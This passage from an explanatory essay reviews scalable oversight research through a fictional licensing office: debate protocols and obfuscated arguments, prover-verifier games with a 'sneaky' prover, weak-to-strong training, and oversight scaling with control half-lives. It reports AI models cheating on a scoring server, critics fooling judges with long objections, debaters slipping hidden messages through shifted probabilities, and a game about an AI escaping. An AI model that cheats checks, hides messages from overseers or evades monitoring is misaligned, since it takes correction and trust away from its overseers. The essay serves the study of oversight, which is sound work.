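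People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Ines states the probability that a reviewer would say yes. She and Teo then each pick a number between 0 and 1, add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no higher than her stated probability, the answer is recorded as yes. Neither can control the result as long as the other picks at random. If Teo thinks her probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the official checks it by asking reviewers the question many times. Without this rule, Ines could pick a convenient answer at every uncertain step. Each answer would look plausible, but together they could lead to a very unlikely conclusion.

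The drawback is that Ines has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Halving the dispute avoids that work only if Teo can tell which half to attack.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tried debate with people in both roles, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

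Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors without finding them, but finding them is far harder. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to be sure which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the honest proof. In other cases, the honest and dishonest arguments are harder to tell apart.

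Their recipe for such an argument starts with a conclusion that may be false. The debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the conclusion is true, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts that claim, then repeats the process many times. If the conclusion is false, about half of these claims will be false too, and the debater can use them to support almost anything without knowing which ones are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

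They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short enough, or hold even if a few steps are wrong. They also think experts are often entitled to be 90% confident of something they can't support with an argument a layperson could check step by step. For example, Teo might be right to think that the new Ines would lose interest in her friends, but his reasons might come from long acquaintance with minds like hers.

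### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove the incentive to obfuscate by changing who has to find the mistake. In their protocol, Ines, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Teo, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Ines then has to pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If she can't find a bad estimate, Teo wins.

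Suppose Ines makes the two claims about RSA-2048, with X near the middle of the range where its factors might be. Teo can give each a 50% chance. Ines can beat him only by saying which estimate is too low, and she doesn't know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can win against it, on average over many questions.

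An honest prover can also lose, however. If Ines's design is safe only when all 1,000 components are sound, Teo can give each component a 99.9% chance. If their faults are independent, the chance that all are sound is then only about 37%. Every component may in fact be sound, but she would have to convince the official that 99.9% was too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false, and so gives up completeness to protect soundness. (The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly. Three researchers found the error and corrected it, and joined the paper's authors.)

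In October 2026 the same three researchers, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the judge would accept if most of the published research supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Ines says that 66 are sound and support her. If she is wrong that a majority do, then at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing which ones those are, Teo can pick one of the 66 at random and have more than a one in four chance of finding one she is wrong about.

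If Ines says that exactly 50 papers support her, one false entry would overturn the majority, and Teo's chance of picking it falls to one in 50. Under the protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, in which case she loses. Otherwise, they continue with the paper he has picked, and she divides her claim about it into smaller claims. If he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim in each of three rounds, he has at least a one in 64 chance of ending up with a false claim that the official can check. Repeating the debate 200 times would catch her more than 95% of the time. Checking every claim instead, with 99 in each round, would take about 970,000 judgments.

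These guarantees hold for each question separately, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to get people's judgments is to ask for them. Chen and colleagues use spot checks to verify closely related robust computations, but their method needs a full description of the computation at the start. In a debate, Ines can work out how to divide her claim as she goes. The official only needs to agree in advance to a rule for combining the parts, such as going by the majority.

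Checklists remain the hardest case. If one bad component is enough to make the design unsafe, and neither Ines nor Teo can find it, the official can do little better than ask about all 1,000 components. Debate helps with a checklist only if Teo can find flaws that the official would miss on his own.

### Learning what the judge will accept

Most of this theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that debate is a training method, so theorists should ask what the debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts. The debaters don't know at first what the judge accepts as proof. They never see the right answers and have to work out the truth from the verdicts.

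Lechner and colleagues describe problems that debaters could learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated, but can never learn to solve as adversaries. Wrong verdicts can also do more harm than errors in ordinary training, where each wrong label adds roughly one mistake. In some debate problems, the number of extra mistakes grows with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If that learner would make ten mistakes, 100 wrong verdicts could add on the order of 1,000 more.

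Human judges are likely to make the same mistakes repeatedly. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the institute's safety case and Anthropic's research agenda both treat systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Ines is not in training, so the objection applies to her less directly. But she and Teo would study the office's past decisions, and if officials reliably overlooked one kind of fault, applicants would learn to rely on that.

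*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a different case for cooperation by proving that a weak judge does better with two advisers who try to resolve their disagreement than with two who argue to win, provided both have a reasonable sense of how likely they are to be right. When the advisers usually reach agreement, the judge's own ability hardly matters. This helps if the advisers are honest, but if Ines and Teo have made a deal, the official loses the only warning he would have had, which is their disagreement.

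### Experiments with people as judges

Early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes in consultancy came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

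Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested language models on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this to mean that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting passages the judge lacked. Quoting passages is useful, but it is easier than helping a judge understand something. Elasky and colleagues also point out that consultancy looks worse than it should if the adviser must defend answers it doesn't believe.

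More recent studies have tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short rounds. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. The table shows how often judges were right before and after debate.

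| Study | Judge | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |

In both studies, people improved after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and an office that approved enhancements with that accuracy would make many mistakes. The debate group in that study also happened to start well below the other group.

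When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read the debates, giving more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Among language models, discussion could do harm. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time when they were right, but only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong. An office that wanted several judges would therefore do better to choose people who think differently, and probably to collect their verdicts before they talk.

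### Experiments with weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues found no general benefit from debate when language models were the judges. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's decline, shown in the table, could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. They had a stronger model solve programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, which was free to agree, said whether each solution was right, and a weaker model then judged the solution. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that it could not do well by approving everything.

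In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only the solver. One of the three paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which could solve 12.5%, so a judge can benefit even when it is far weaker. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, which are the errors a licensing office would care most about. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism was nearly as good as a full debate.

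In the other two pairings, debate had no effect. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often after receiving criticism, and summarized the criticism as testimony instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the result agrees with the theory about checklists, in which success depended on Teo finding what the official would miss. It also suggests that before relying on Teo, the official should test whether he is better than the office at spotting flaws in designs whose faults are already known.

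Those judges heard debaters that had not been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When the judge also heard from a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers.

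To get this result, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, which the judge found convincing whether or not they were sound, and it soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle points. They think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts it. Wells and colleagues, working at the same time, found that debate made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Lying may be harder than refuting a lie when the judge follows the argument closely, but length also swayed these judges.

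### Steering a judge with true statements

Even if the official reaches the right verdict, Ines may have influenced his other beliefs. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could mislead people with a series of true claims. Their remedy was to let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. That protects the verdict, but Ines might want to mislead the official about something the verdict doesn't depend on.

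*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If the bridge is unsafe, plenty of true evidence will show it, and the debater can pick the evidence that also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right conclusion about the bridge but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

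Holland and colleagues work this out for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Ines states the probability of each answer. Teo's own estimates are not exact, so he objects only if a probability is clearly wrong. Ines can therefore convey a hidden message by shifting all her probabilities slightly in one direction, with little effect on her chance of winning. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the total information grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair after 100 tosses, but its bias is usually noticeable after 10,000.

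They suggest letting Teo object when recent steps consistently lean one way, even if each step is acceptable alone. Looking back over 100 steps would let him detect a shift about a tenth the size of the smallest he could detect in a single step. In their analysis, a debater with a true claim and no hidden message still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts the probabilities by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy requires the official to do more checking, and it addresses only this one way of sending a message.

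The analysis measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether people notice it or change their minds. But any debate with more than one good argument offers this opportunity. Ines could show that her design is safe by comparing it at length with a rival's failed prototype. Everything she said might be true and relevant, and Teo would have no reason to object, since objecting wouldn't help him win. The official would then review the rival's application with a low opinion of the rival. To prevent that, the office could give the rival's case to an official who had not heard the debate.

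## Training strong minds so that weaker ones can check or teach them

Proofs, random questions and debate are attempts to test what Ines produces without changing how she works. AI developers can start earlier, because they decide how a model is trained. They can reward it for answers that a weaker judge can check. They can also have the weaker judge teach it, hoping that it will learn the lesson better than the judge knows it.

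### Correct answers that nobody can follow

Training a model only to be right can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

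Nothing in the training rewarded concealment. The reward simply took no account of whether anyone could read the work.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a prover–verifier game. The prover is a large language model, and the verifier is a much smaller one, usually made with about a thousandth of the computing power. The researchers know the right answer to every problem. They train the two models on separate halves of the problems, in rounds with two stages:

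1. They show the verifier a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and train it to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover against that verifier. Its instructions tell it, at random, to be "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

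The prover's new solutions then join the verifier's examples for the next round, so a trick that worked once is unlikely to work again. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's examples change.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round got as far as "five times 9" but gave the result as 36. A sneaky solution from two rounds later multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75. A verifier that had only learned to check arithmetic would catch the first mistake but not the second.

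The verifier can also learn to score well by spotting the sneaky prover's writing style instead of checking the mathematics. In early rounds, a tiny program could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put less weight on persuading the verifier, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

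### What the training achieved

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers solely to deceive them. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one-thousandth the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

In this experiment, however, a verifier smaller than the prover worked better than one of equal size, provided the gap was not too large. The equal-sized verifier did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover it trained wrote accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they may also have chosen poor settings. With a verifier only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated.

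In the main test with people, 75 raters made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. No person had rated anything for clarity during training, so solutions written for a small model also suited people.

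The sneaky prover may have improved too. In a pilot with ten raters, people became worse at judging its solutions in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. If the result holds up, it is a serious drawback, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, and anyone who can change the instructions gets a model practised at deception.

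### The price of readable work

The helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be right (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Ines might face a similar loss if a licensing office accepted only readable designs.

The tax may come from requiring the prover to find the answer and convince a small verifier in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these tasks by first training a solver to be right, then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the ordinary game. The models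 were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

A translation may not show how the solver found its answer, so it helps with checking work but not with detecting a hidden aim. All these experiments used problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many such subjects would still write checkable solutions when nobody knows the answer, but they have not tested this.

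### Why the verifier must commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced such games between learning machines in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Their prover always argues for "yes", whatever the truth, and their verifier tries to give the right answer. They asked which side should commit to its strategy first.

If the prover goes first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier can adapt to messages that differ in any way between true and false claims and reject the false ones. If the verifier goes first, it can commit to a rule that accepts only good evidence, and the prover then does best by supplying good evidence whenever it exists. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the case. Otherwise it could settle on the right answer to that case without learning how to check claims.

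In one test by Anil and colleagues, an image of 100 red and blue squares contained a plus sign in one of the two colours. The prover argued that the plus was a particular colour, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, or of the most similar-looking patch if the claim was false, and the verifier learned to look there and check the colour. The researchers then froze the verifier and used much more computing power to search for messages that would fool it. It still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim.

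This gives the licensing office another reason to publish its standards before anyone applies. It should also train officials on dishonest applications as well as honest ones.

### Guarantees on average and against every prover

A verifier that rejects 99% of the false claims researchers could construct may still not be sound, because soundness covers anything a prover might do. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried to narrow the gap between test results and soundness by letting a learned verifier question a learned prover over several rounds. They proved that the stable outcomes of this game correspond to valid interactive proofs.

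The proof assumes that training minimises the verifier's worst error, but ordinary training minimises its average error. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 programs and is wrong about ten, all with the same rare kind of bug. It is 99.9% accurate on average, but a prover that picks which program to submit will pick one with that bug every time. Hammond and Adam-Day also showed that Anil and colleagues' game, in which the prover sends a single message, matches valid proofs only under restrictive assumptions.

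In their main experiment, GPT-4o argued about whether short programs met their specifications, and the smaller GPT-4o mini judged. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised the judge's accuracy by about 11% over a judge trained alone. A later change to the training method made the lone judge much more accurate as well, so some of that advantage probably came from how the researchers had first trained the lone judge. They say their method does not guarantee safety and involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

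In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) get a firmer guarantee by using a fixed, handwritten verifier that has been proved sound. They train only the prover, which has to convince the verifier of each answer, and they call the trained prover a self-proving model.

One of the models that Amit and colleagues trained finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. A prover can establish this by supplying two integers, 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so it can't be larger than 18. The verifier checks the arithmetic and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. A prover that claimed the answer was 9 couldn't find two integers that work, because adding or subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always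 gives a multiple of 18.

The verifier rejects false answers for every pair of numbers, with any prover, except for the small chance of error its design allows. The model's ability to prove true answers is assured only on average, over the kinds of question it trained on. If it convinces the verifier 96% of the time, and the verifier accepts a false answer at most 1% of the time, then at least 95% of its answers are right. Someone with one important question can run the verifier on that answer instead of relying on the average. The model may fail to produce a proof for an unusual question, which reduces completeness but doesn't affect soundness.

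An office would want this arrangement with Ines, but it works only when somebody can write a sound verifier for the claim. Otherwise the office has to use a verifier trained on examples, and knows only how that verifier did on the cases and attacks people tried.

### Students who outperform their teachers

A weak overseer might also teach the stronger mind directly. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples, a strong model learns from those labels, and researchers test whether the strong model does better than the weak one.

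They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If the student is right 75% of the time, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so with the same ceiling, a teacher at 88% and a student at 89% would also give 0.5.

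A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a good deal about the subject. The teacher's labels mainly show which of its existing abilities to use. Similarly, someone with poor French can order fish from a French chef and get a far better dish than they could have described.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiments of this kind. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On a range of language tasks, such as judging sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

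Students did worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, though students could recover more than 40% when their teacher was only slightly weaker than they were. On predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest to what overseers want to teach, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough to align much more capable models.

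### Learning what the teacher would say

Suppose the official marks 1,000 old designs as safe or unsafe, and mistakenly approves every design that would slowly make its owner indifferent to friends. A student that studies his marks could learn which designs are safe, or which designs he would call safe. Further training on his marks favours the second rule, because only that rule matches all of them, including the mistaken approvals.

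Random slips do less damage because they follow no pattern that a student could learn. Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. They also saw students begin to copy errors during training. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also concludes that the teacher must be fairly good and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

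Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people. The students had no particular knowledge of how small models go wrong, whereas a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say. The text the students were first trained on probably also included similar questions with answers, so knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to draw out.

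A model trained to win a verifier's approval may learn to win it with wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover only for convincing the verifier. Against early verifiers, it learned to persuade with wrong solutions until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. Verifiers trained on these failures generally took longer to fool.

A student might also be scheming against its teacher, and Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong training would work in that case. He suggests training models on difficult subjects that people can judge well, such as cryptography, and hoping that what they learn carries over to subjects people can't judge. But he adds that a scheming model could probably tell which subjects people can judge. Burns and colleagues' reward for confidence wouldn't protect against scheming either, because it strengthens whatever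 the student was already inclined to say.

### AI researchers work on the problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study in which AI models looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the most promising known methods, using two small open models as teacher and student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and submitting their ideas to a server that scored them. They reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

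The copies had worked on chat tasks. When the researchers tried their best method on new subjects, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic notes that this was a single early trial, but also that the copies tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

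Some of them also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the student's most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, one ran the program against tests and read off the result. The researchers caught the cheating and disqualified the entries.

The study involved two kinds of oversight. A small teacher supervised its student and barely held it back, at least on chat tasks, while people supervised AI researchers that had outperformed them. The people could do this because they had the correct answers needed to calculate the PGR and could still understand what the AI researchers had done. Anthropic warns that people may not always be able to understand such work. For most questions about safety, they already lack the correct answers, so they can't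 calculate a PGR.

### Students who can refuse

Kirchner and colleagues reset their prover before every round and had it practise deception in half its exercises. Doing the same to Ines would require her consent, and would mean repeatedly erasing what she had learned and training her to mislead officials. To measure her PGR, the office would also need another copy of her, trained on the correct answers.

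Ines might agree to some of this, but her agreement would mean less if she couldn't get a licence without it. Even if she agreed freely, the results might not carry over to her. The models practised on thousands of problems with known answers, whereas Ines may apply once in ten years, and nobody will know for some time whether her design was safe. The office could probably improve applications by offering faster decisions to applicants who write clearly. But an incentive changes what Ines chooses to write without changing how she thinks, and it stops working when she has more to gain by being obscure.

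The verifier's half of the game is easier to adapt, because officials can accept training as part of their job. The office could pay Teo and other enhanced citizens to write designs with hidden flaws, mix them with sound ones, and tell the officials afterwards which were flawed. This training would not require altering Ines or making the officials her equals.

Kim and Lee's translator is promising for the same reason. If it were ordinary software, the office could train it on designs with known faults, and Ines could keep thinking however she liked. But Kim and Lee built their translator from the same model as their solver. If only a mind like Ines's could follow her design well enough to translate it, the translator might be a person too, and the office would then need its consent as well.

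## How large a gap an overseer can bridge

Most of the experiments described so far paired one weak judge with one strong model. A licensing office would also want to know how quickly oversight gets worse as citizens get further ahead of its officials. If the official can oversee Ines but not somebody twice as far ahead of him, the state could let the gap grow to a known limit before it had to enhance anyone.

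### Turning a gap into a probability

Chess players measure gaps in skill with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If an overseer's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an equal opponent, 24% of the time when 200 points behind, 9% when 400 points behind, and about 1% when 800 points behind.

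Engels and colleagues play AI models against one another to give each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. They take their ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

In their model, skill at a task rises in a straight line between the floor and the ceiling that the counting game illustrated:

skill = floor + α(*g* − *g*₁),

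where *g* is general ability, *g*₁ is the ability at which a player can first do the task at all, and α is the number of points of skill that each further point of ability brings. Overseeing and evading can have different values of α.

An overseer who is 400 points behind in general ability can therefore have a better than 9% chance of winning. Suppose α is ½ for both Ines and the official, and the task gives neither an advantage at equal ability. The official is then only 200 points behind at the task and wins 24% of the time. If α is still ½ but the task gives the overseer a 300-point advantage over an equally able opponent, the official is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time. Freivalds' check on matrix products is an extreme case, because extra ability doesn't help the prover at all.

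### Four games

Engels and colleagues tested up to 14 language models in four games, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player in six with a hidden role | Overseers | 13.5% |
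| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault planted in a program | The overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games partly because guessing works better in it. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so 10% in those games represents more skill than it appears to.

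The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so every figure in the last column comes from extending a fitted line beyond the data. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest models beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, and the fall to 10% is entirely extrapolated. Stronger models also did better in that game mainly because they more often produced a program that met its rules. Among the programs that met the rules, those written by stronger models were no harder for overseers to catch.

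The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight tasks that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which extra ability helps overseers more than it helps those they oversee. An office can sometimes arrange this by changing what it asks for. For example, it could require Ines to supply a proof that a kernel can check, so that the official needs no more skill as she becomes more able.

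### When several small steps beat one large one

The office could also put other people between the official and Ines. In nested oversight, each level oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Bostrom's hierarchy of emulations works this way. The gap at each level is smaller, but every level has to succeed. If the levels succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances.

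Suppose the total gap in general ability is *G* points, divided into *n* equal steps, and skill at the task rises point for point with general ability on both sides. Suppose also that the task gives an overseer an advantage of *a* points over an equally able opponent. At each step, the overseer is *G*/*n* − *a* points behind, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

[1/(1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ.

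The table shows this calculation for a gap of 800 points, first for a task with an advantage of 600 points and then for a task that favours neither side.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer has a 600-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, a single overseer is 200 points behind at the task. In a chain of four, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 10 times out of 11, so all four succeed 68% of the time, or (10/11)⁴. Adding more levels after that lowers the chance of success, because each one adds another chance of failure and barely improves the odds at the others.

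If the task doesn't favour the overseer, smaller steps bring each overseer's chance of success closer to even but never above it. Adding a step then lowers the overall chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. For tasks that very strongly favour the overseer, they show that the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10)/400, where *G* is the total gap in Elo points, or about one step for every 174 points.

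If greater ability helps the overseen system more than the overseer, a chain of oversight can work at low levels of ability and fail at higher ones. Engels and colleagues calculate that, for Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a limited range of ability gaps and one step is best for larger gaps.

The calculation assumes that a mind that passes its check becomes a trustworthy overseer of the next one. But a person who passes a test of her memory design has not shown that she would report a friend. The calculation also assumes that the levels are independent, which they may not be. If four levels each succeed 10 times out of 11, but all tend to fail on the same occasions, the chain can succeed up to 91% of the time instead of 68%. A mistake at one level might instead make mistakes at the next more likely, and multiplying the separate chances would then be too optimistic.

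### How long control lasts

A chance of success that sounds high for one decision may be too low for an office that has to keep succeeding. Suppose that in each period there is a probability *p* of a failure that ends the office's control for good. The chance that it still has control after *k* periods is (1 − *p*)^*k*. This falls to one half when

*k* = ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1%, *k* is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69. Engels and colleagues call *k* periods the control half-life. It is 69 years if the period is a year, but less than six years if the period is a month. If the risk built up with Ines's experience instead of with calendar time, and she lived at a thousand times normal speed, the office would reach the 69-year half-life in about 25 days.

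Cutting *p*, the chance of losing control in each period, to 0.1% extends the half-life to about 693 periods. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the yearly risk of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of losing control would give a half-life of about 6,900 years. If oversight succeeded only 10% of the time, the office would probably lose control in the first period.

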